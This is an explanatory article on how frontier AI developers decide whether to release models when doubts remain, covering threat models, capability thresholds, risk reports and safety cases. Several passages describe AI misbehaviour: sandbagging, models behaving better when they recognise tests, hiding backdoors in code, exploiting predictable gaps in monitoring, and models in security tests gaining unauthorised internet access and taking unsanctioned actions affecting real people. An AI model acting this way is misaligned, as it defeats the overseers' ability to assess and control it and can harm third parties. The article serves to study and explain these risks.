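# Go or no-go release decisions for frontier AI models when doubts remain on record

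## What a release decision is and what is recorded before it

A release decision is a developer's choice to release a trained AI model, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Before making this choice about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models, developers now write down what they could not establish about the dangers. On 1 September 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public with the same biology safeguards as the previous version. In the accompanying *System Card* (2026), the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Whether such statements of doubt change what a company decides, and by how much, is an open question.

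The same decision also produced a limited release. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as Fable 5.1 but looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, it paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

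### From trained model to public release

The large developers follow roughly the same steps, which the biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows in some detail. Testing starts from a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause harm with or through a model, and how. Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of one of the few specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. For each threat model, the developer defines a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger protection.

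Testers often use a "helpful-only" copy of the model, one without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic combined automated tasks with red teaming, in which people try to get as much dangerous help from the model as they can and then grade it. Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tasks. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability, and it matched the top performers among 57 human specialists on a task of designing RNA sequences. But in the red teaming, biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found dose figures that were guesses, and the model kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request.

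Comparing these results with the thresholds took judgment. Anthropic did not settle whether the model had passed the lower threshold, but applied the matching protections as if it had. The higher threshold required more evidence because Anthropic wanted to rule it out. Ruling out a threshold means showing, to a stated standard, that a model has not reached it. Anthropic called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this, and its conclusion relied on weaknesses that the red teamers had found. But the red teamers had mostly worked with the helpful-only copy, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that copy than in the finished model. The finished model may therefore have been closer to the threshold than this part of the evidence suggested, and Anthropic wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence.

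A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer registers gains in ability. A top score could then come from a model just past the test's ceiling or from one far beyond it. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

The next item is safeguards, the measures that lower the chance of harm. Here they included classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers as they happen), access controls, rewards for outsiders who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic also kept broader biology restrictions on this model than on weaker ones, even though it had concluded that the model was below the higher threshold. Doubt probably influenced the decision to release the model with these broader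 restrictions. This is uncertain because Anthropic cited the model's advanced abilities as the reason for them, and the card doesn't show how much of the decision was due to doubt rather than the scores.

Then people inside the company review the evidence, and someone signs the decision. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it.

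In the final step, the developer publishes a system card with the model, reporting the model's tests, safeguards and known problems. The developer has already decided to release the model by then, so outsiders can use the card to check the reasoning but not to stop the release. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how large the risks of all its current models are.

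### The size of a risk and the firmness of the estimate

Residual risk is the risk estimated to remain after accounting for safeguards. Residual uncertainty is what is still unknown about the size of that risk or whether the estimate is sound. People often confuse the two because a phrase like "we cannot exclude harm" can mean either.

Suppose two models have the same kind of filter against dangerous requests. Testers get past the first filter in 100 of 100,000 attempts and past the second in 1 of 1,000. The best estimate for both is one success per thousand attempts, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per thousand for the first model and from about 0.03 to 5.6 for the second, which was tested far less. If company policy sets a limit of 2 per thousand, both models pass when the limit applies to the best estimate, but only the first passes when the top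 of the interval must be below 2.

Residual uncertainty matters at least to the decision whether to delay release, even for someone who only wants to minimize expected harm. If they can't learn more before deciding, they can reasonably treat both filters as failing once per thousand attempts, regardless of how wide each interval is. But the width matters when more testing is possible, because another thousand attempts would barely change the estimate for the well-tested model and could change the other severalfold.

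A worse problem is that the intervals in this example assume the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. If the testers were less skilled or less patient, even a million attempts would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. This is the doubt about soundness in the definition above, and repeating the same test does not reduce it.

Doubt sometimes affects the risk rating itself. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only the new rating would not know whether the company had found more danger or become less confident in its earlier estimate.

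### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic line in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In his usage risk covers cases where the probabilities are known, from calculation or from long records, and uncertainty covers cases where they are not. One of his examples was champagne: a maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a steady share of them do, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost of business. Later writers, among them Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, added ignorance, where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. (In everyday talk about AI, including the terms "residual risk" and "risk report", "risk" is looser than Knight's and covers all of these.)

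Release decisions contain all three. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. That is close to risk in Knight's sense because it is a frequency over a large sample, though it counts only the cases that the monitoring caught. Whether a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with the model is a matter of uncertainty. The outcome has been identified, but there is no record of such attempts to calculate a rate from, and the experts disagreed. Two chemistry specialists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it a zero.

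Ignorance would mean that some route to catastrophe is not yet in any developer's threat model. Current examples are hard to give because such routes have not been identified, but the lists of threats do change. Anthropic added sabotage by its own AI systems as a separate category only in February 2026. In its case on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a numbered claim that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", which no test result can establish.

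Many Bayesian statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty because, they argue, anyone who has to act can be asked what odds they would accept, and the answer is a probability. In this sense, a developer that releases a model has in effect bet on its safety, whether or not it wrote down a number. But the number alone would not show whether it came from 100,000 attempts or from one afternoon's discussion, and a recorded doubt adds that information.

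### How the policies moved from lists of controls to arguments

The policies that govern these decisions are recent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It defined levels of ability and the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, but METR found none in those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

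Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A model that Anthropic could not confidently place below the thresholds therefore needed the same safeguards as one above them.

This became harder to work with as models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied commitment to pause and introduced risk reports. The main reason the company gave was that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful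 developers would set the pace. The new policy lets the company argue partly from marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already impose, but its board and a separate trust must approve a risk report if that argument plays a major role.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The company treats these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. In October 2024 it had already replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

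Other industries call such a document a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it and someone else reviews it before it goes to whoever makes the go or no-go decision. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that design rules let companies comply without thinking about safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that safety cases work is limited. Practitioners mostly rate them as effective, but critics say they can give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or check.

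Opinions on the 2026 change differ. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance they still preferred candour to a promise the company would not keep. They also reported the argument that a company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers very burdensome measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. That seems a fair point about the old text, but the company can revise the new text just as easily. Doubt helped determine which safeguards a model needed under the old rule, whereas the people who sign now weigh it as one consideration among several in an argument.

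### Which documents the law requires

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and the Seoul commitments were voluntary too. California law now requires part of the practice. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the passage METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The Act also requires a published report with each new frontier model, which makes part of the system card a legal requirement. Williams and Freund note that it also mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

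The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, but the Act's duties apply even to developers who don't sign it. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for both regimes, so the same model is now subject to a voluntary policy and a legally required one, with largely overlapping thresholds. The California law lets the developer set those thresholds, so a company can break the law much more easily by ignoring its own framework than by writing a lenient one.

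## How unresolved doubts are written down

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published at least five documents assessing how dangerous its models were. Many of the same doubts recur, but the way they are recorded varies more, from two words in a table to a critical review by outsiders.

### Where the doubts come from

Some doubts come from saturated tests, where a top score no longer shows how capable a model is. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it hoped to develop new ways of measuring research ability, "especially as current methods saturate".

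A low score can also mislead, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. They may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One section of the February report is headed "Could this picture be distorted by sandbagging?"

Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report, "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an experiment from the same document. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. On one set of coding tasks, this version cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often gave that as the reason in its written reasoning. The original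 version's cheating rate hardly changed. Because Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to behave badly, the experiment is good evidence that the effect is possible but only weak evidence of how common it is in released models.

Threat models can be incomplete. In February Anthropic named eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, and added a ninth heading, "Other pathways". Mowshowitz objects that good answers to the eight listed dangers offer little reassurance about unlisted ones, because the company prepared for exactly those eight. The eight would be a fair sample of all the dangers only if the company had prepared without knowing the list.

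Safeguards are often untested or don't exist yet. One of the eight pathways is a model hiding backdoors in code for a future model to use. Anthropic wrote in August, about countering this, that "we nonetheless believe that such mitigation should be possible". Safeguards that have been tested can still have known weaknesses. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use has a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had caught.

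The last source of doubt is redaction. Anthropic wrote in its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 that "some text has been redacted in this public version of the report" because the text would help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets. One appendix of the February Risk Report is titled "Appendix redacted". Anthropic's own staff can read these passages, so the doubt exists only for outsiders. Reviewers can reduce it somewhat. For the 2025 pilot of these reports, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

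### Ratings, confidence statements, limitations and dissents

The shortest way to record a doubt is to rate the risk in a few words. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "Very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons "Very low but not negligible". For new weapons, it wrote "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only in this last rating did Anthropic describe its uncertainty separately from the size of the risk.

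A confidence statement applies to a single proposition instead of the whole risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They said these two points were not sufficient on their own, and then analysed the most salient pathways one at a time. A statement like this is more useful to a critic than a rating because it identifies the premise that might be wrong.

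A limitations section lists ways the argument could fail. It usually doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so readers have to judge that themselves.

Reviewers' dissents are the only form of recorded doubt that the developer does not write. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

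The weight a review deserves depends on what the reviewers saw and were free to publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

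### The misalignment argument of August 2026

In the August report, Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned, even if nobody has observed it, when it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for the model.

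The quantity to estimate is the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations, after safeguards. Anthropic set aside two parts of this total by arguing that each is small. One is harm by routes other than the eight pathways (Claim 7), and the other is harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose (Claim 8). It divided the remainder into three kinds:

- Known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists.
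- Unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

The risk from each kind is then a product:

R = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic described each term in words, roughly as follows.

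| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, as examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls this breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the terms. That is fair, but the breakdown has the practical benefit of letting a critic point to the term they dispute.

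Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, which is not in the table. Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to assess and control them. The evidence is that, in tests, the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving their plans out of their written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing the right moments to act. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

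Claim 2, on known misalignment, relies on Anthropic's interpretation of the bad behaviour it has seen. The company thinks the models were trying too hard to complete their tasks and had no harmful aim of their own.

For Claim 3, Anthropic gave four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The first two, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment (tests and audits that look for bad behaviour in the model), each make it "unlikely". The other two, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned and a study of the training actually used, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these are not fully independent, because the first two are both reassuring only if the models could not have hidden what they were doing.

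Claim 4 makes the same kind of argument about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence, because rare behaviour is harder to find. Anthropic also argued that a catastrophe would require a model to get many steps right, which current models probably can't do. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment isn't very useful, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, and that could cover much of its ordinary use.

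Claim 5 is about catching harmful actions in time. Anthropic reasoned that where the damage is reversible, a model would have to try many times, that many attempts would fall where the company monitors, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then act on it. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, they will catch at least one of twenty about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the attempts may not be independent. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, and a model that used those gaps could make twenty attempts with no more risk of being caught than if it made one.

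Claim 6 is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment it had not found. Mowshowitz disputes even this, arguing that if such misalignment had gone undetected through training and testing, Anthropic's picture of the model would be badly wrong and its safeguards would probably be aimed at the wrong things. His argument seems logically sound to me, and it means that the safety argument for that kind of misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

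The claims can also fail together. Suppose the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1 per cent and 30 per cent of the harm would go unprevented. Their product is 0.3 per cent. If Claim 1 is false, both figures could rise, say to 10 and 90 per cent, which would make the product 9 per cent, thirty times as large.

Anthropic listed four limitations, each of which threatens a particular claim. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, the alignment assessment is less informative. Some context-dependent misalignment may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect", which would weaken Claim 4. The report also includes a review by Claude,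 which raised the concern that training may have shaped the model to do well on the alignment assessment.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but rated the risk "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate case, in which it had enabled internet access on purpose. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned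 actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of this fits clearly into the eight pathways, so it does not obviously change any term in the table, but it does bear on whether Anthropic would notice a problem, which much of the argument depends on. Mowshowitz points out that the company found its three incidents only through a later search of about 141,000 transcripts, prompted by events at OpenAI. In August, after the report, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR when it discovered that its search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The missed incident supports the decision to raise the rating. The wider scan is somewhat reassuring, though Claude did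 the second stage of it.

There is a standard formula for this kind of step. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where they discussed arguments that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. A very small calculated probability, they pointed out, is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The argument might not be. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then:

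P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. The risk is 0.01 per cent if it is sound and 1 per cent if it isn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the first case contributes 0.0095 per cent and the second 0.05 per cent. The total risk is about 0.06 per cent, six times the 0.01 per cent estimate, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

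If an incident lowers confidence in the argument from 95 to 90 per cent, the total risk rises to about 0.11 per cent, even though the argument itself is unchanged. A company could then consistently rate the risk "low" while holding that its argument supports "very low". With confidence at 95 per cent, cutting the argument's own figure from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent would only lower the total to about 0.05 per cent.

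The risk if the safety argument fails is hard to estimate. The assessor is then left with whatever they would have believed without the argument, which need not be that the model is dangerous. With 95 per cent confidence in the argument, changing this risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent gives a total risk of about 0.015 per cent, and changing it to 10 per cent gives about 0.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, as Anthropic reasoned in words. The formula shows that Anthropic's move up the scale was coherent, but it can't show that one step was the right amount.

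### From the pilot to the August report

Bowman and colleagues wrote the 2025 pilot as practice for a fuller safety argument that Anthropic's policy would later require. They called it a risk report because they described the existing level of risk without claiming to have met a preset limit. They found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

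Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR each reviewed the pilot sabotage risk report. METR's reviewers, who published their findings as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), received both redacted and unredacted drafts. Both teams agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and published without waiting for consensus. They said the process had led to substantial revisions to their threat models and to training changes meant to keep models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

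The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. METR (2026) also reviewed the automated research section of the February Risk Report and later updated its review, again expecting changes to the public version. By then review had become part of the drafting, and readers have to compare versions to see what a dissent achieved.

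In its 7 April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of change but not its size. The company concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted this conclusion but was less confident in the argument for it, and questioned whether the assessment would have caught a coherently misaligned model. Redwood also thought that models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever the assessment found.

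By August Anthropic was calling unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which is easier to defend than a statement that no unknown propensities exist.

### Whether conceded doubts change the conclusions

Mowshowitz welcomed the August report and thought it disclosed a good deal that Anthropic could have kept to itself. He complained that Anthropic repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He found the arguments weaker than he had expected, which modestly lowered his confidence that the risk was low. He was inclined to call the risk "medium".

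Anthropic could reasonably reply that its judgment already accounts for this doubt. If the company allowed for test recognition when it judged pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", lowering its confidence again in the limitations section would count the same doubt twice. The overall rating also changed in August, and the stated reason was uncertainty.

The history supports the reply only in part. Sandbagging and test recognition were both in the February report, when Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". Both were still there in August, and only the run of incidents was new. Incidents probably change the ratings more readily than doubts that have been on record for months. Readers can't check whether Anthropic had counted the older doubts, because it did not publish how much each one added to the estimate. The pilot is better evidence that written doubts matter, since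 its reviews contributed to changes in training even though the rating stayed the same.

Anthropic still went ahead with its next release after raising the rating. It published the August report on the 14th and released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public eighteen days later.

### What a verbal rating tells a decision-maker

People have interpreted probability words differently when no numbers were attached. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate they had all approved, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now attaches probability ranges to its terms, but its "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10 per cent, which would be alarmingly high for a global catastrophe.

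Mowshowitz knows of no strict definitions that distinguish Anthropic's "very low", "low" and "medium". The company has been more precise about severity. In February it explained that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe meant, for example, a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more. Decision-makers need both severity and probability to compare the risk with the benefits of release, but they had a rough number only for severity.

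The missing scale also means that nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether its risk ratings are consistent. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz argues that the total risk could therefore never have been "very low", because it includes this one. Anthropic could answer that "low" is a looser term in a numbered claim than in an overall rating. It had already used the word loosely in February, when it summarised all four of its risks as "low" although it had rated three of them "very low".

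Ratings are still informative because they rank threats against one another, and a change from one report to the next shows which way the company's view has moved. But the company can later revise an earlier rating, which changes the comparison. Mowshowitz notes that in August Anthropic retroactively reclassified a February weapons risk from "very low" to "low". It did so in the part of the report where, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed the missing biology filters.

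Giving a wide numerical range would meet the usual objection to numbers, which is that they look more exact than the evidence allows. A board with a limit of 0.1 per cent could see from an estimate of "between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent" that the estimate does not settle the decision. The word "low" could cover that whole range, so two reviewers who both endorsed it might disagree by a factor of fifty.

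## How capability thresholds treat doubt

Developers set capability thresholds so that they don't have to argue over words like "low" at every release. But tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, and then the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

A policy can require safeguards once someone has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or it can require them until someone has ruled that ability out. The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. In that case, the first allows a developer to release the model without extra safeguards, and the second does not.

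### Which rule each company uses

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, a model could stay on the baseline protections only if staff could rule out that it had reached a capability threshold. They had to show that they had considered every threat model carrying substantial risk, and that their tests gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". They also had to show that researchers with an attacker's likely resources could not elicit those skills from a copy without safeguards, and to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If staff could not show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, the company anticipated a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

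The rule had gaps. It required full testing only for a model notably more capable than the last one tested, defined as a fourfold increase in effective training scale or six months of accumulated improvements. And if Anthropic had failed to rule out its higher biology threshold, it would have had to apply safeguards that it had not yet specified.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a rule that requires safeguards only once a capability has been shown. Safeguards must be in place before release if a model reaches "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is High from test results and "holistic judgment". If the automated test results stay below preset levels, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further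 action.

OpenAI softens this in several ways. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross the threshold. Where a model might be sandbagging, the company would work around the sandbagging or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. Once a model counts as High, the burden of proof reverses, and the group must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends release.

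Google DeepMind also waits for a positive result under its Frontier Safety Framework, but it adds a margin. It defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches one. The margin gives some of the protection of a rule that requires developers to rule a capability out, provided the tests can detect that capability.

### From named tests to a "strong argument"

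Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests fixed in advance. It named placeholder tasks for judging autonomy, set three months between rounds of testing and called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later Anthropic reported that it had not fully kept to these rules. One round of tests was three days late. Staff had replaced the named autonomy tasks with others they thought better. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason in writing, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

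Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. A test that is three days late is a weak argument for looser rules. The sixfold margin is a better one, because Anthropic said that existing techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and a developer can't keep to a margin it can't measure. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months and asked for an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

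In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. It recommended that developers make a "strong argument" instead, and acknowledged that they might have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

Developers also have to prove something different now. The 2024 case was about ability, so a developer could make it only for a model that was weak enough. The 2026 argument is about harm, and a developer can make it for a very capable model by showing that the safeguards are hard to get around. Doubts about ability therefore matter less than before, and doubts about safeguards matter more. Williams and Freund point out that some of what Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry used to be its own unconditional commitment. Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors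 do, to keep at least its existing filters, access controls and security (a package it calls ASL-3) at its chemical and biological thresholds.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose testers ask a model 60 times to complete a dangerous step, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

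(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.049

Under the rule of three, if a model fails all n attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Sixty failures without a success are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in twenty. An attacker who tried that model twenty times would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, which is dangerous if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

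In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers noted that Anthropic's September decision may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If ten randomly chosen experts all say that a model falls short, up to 26 per cent of the wider pool of experts could still disagree. With three experts, the limit is 63 per cent. These limits are rough because they treat each expert's judgement like one failed attempt, and an expert who works with a model for hours learns much more than that.

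A success rate is also not the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, which is what the people deciding want to know. They can get that from Bayes' rule, which combines what they believed before the test with how often the test is right. Suppose they start with a 20 per cent probability that the model has crossed. The test catches 70 per cent of real crossings and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that have not crossed. After a negative result:

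P(crossed | negative) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

If the test catches only 30 per cent of crossings, the same calculation gives 0.14 / 0.90, or about 16 per cent, so a negative result lowers the starting estimate of 20 per cent only slightly.

A second negative result from an equally accurate, independent test would cut the 7 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if both tests miss crossings for the same reason, such as the model holding back or the testers giving it too little time, the second result would barely lower the figure.

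Poor elicitation of this kind may have affected the Mythos 5.1 tests. On the RNA design task, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human specialists had up to two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and suspected that the model could have done better with more. Nobody can measure how often such a test would catch a model that has crossed a threshold, because that would require models already known to have crossed it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer also cannot ethically test whether its model could take a new weapon from design to use.

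When the estimated probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold is 7 or 16 per cent, the burden of proof determines whether safeguards are required. A company that required them until the probability fell below 5 per cent would keep them in both cases, while one that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would not require them in either.

The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. Under a ruling-out rule, a developer with a weak test must keep the safeguards, so it has a reason to build a better test. A weak test is convenient for the developer under a showing rule, because it is less likely to detect a capability that would require safeguards. OpenAI's instruction to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model partly addresses this, but it relies on OpenAI to try hard even though the company benefits from a weak test.

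### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

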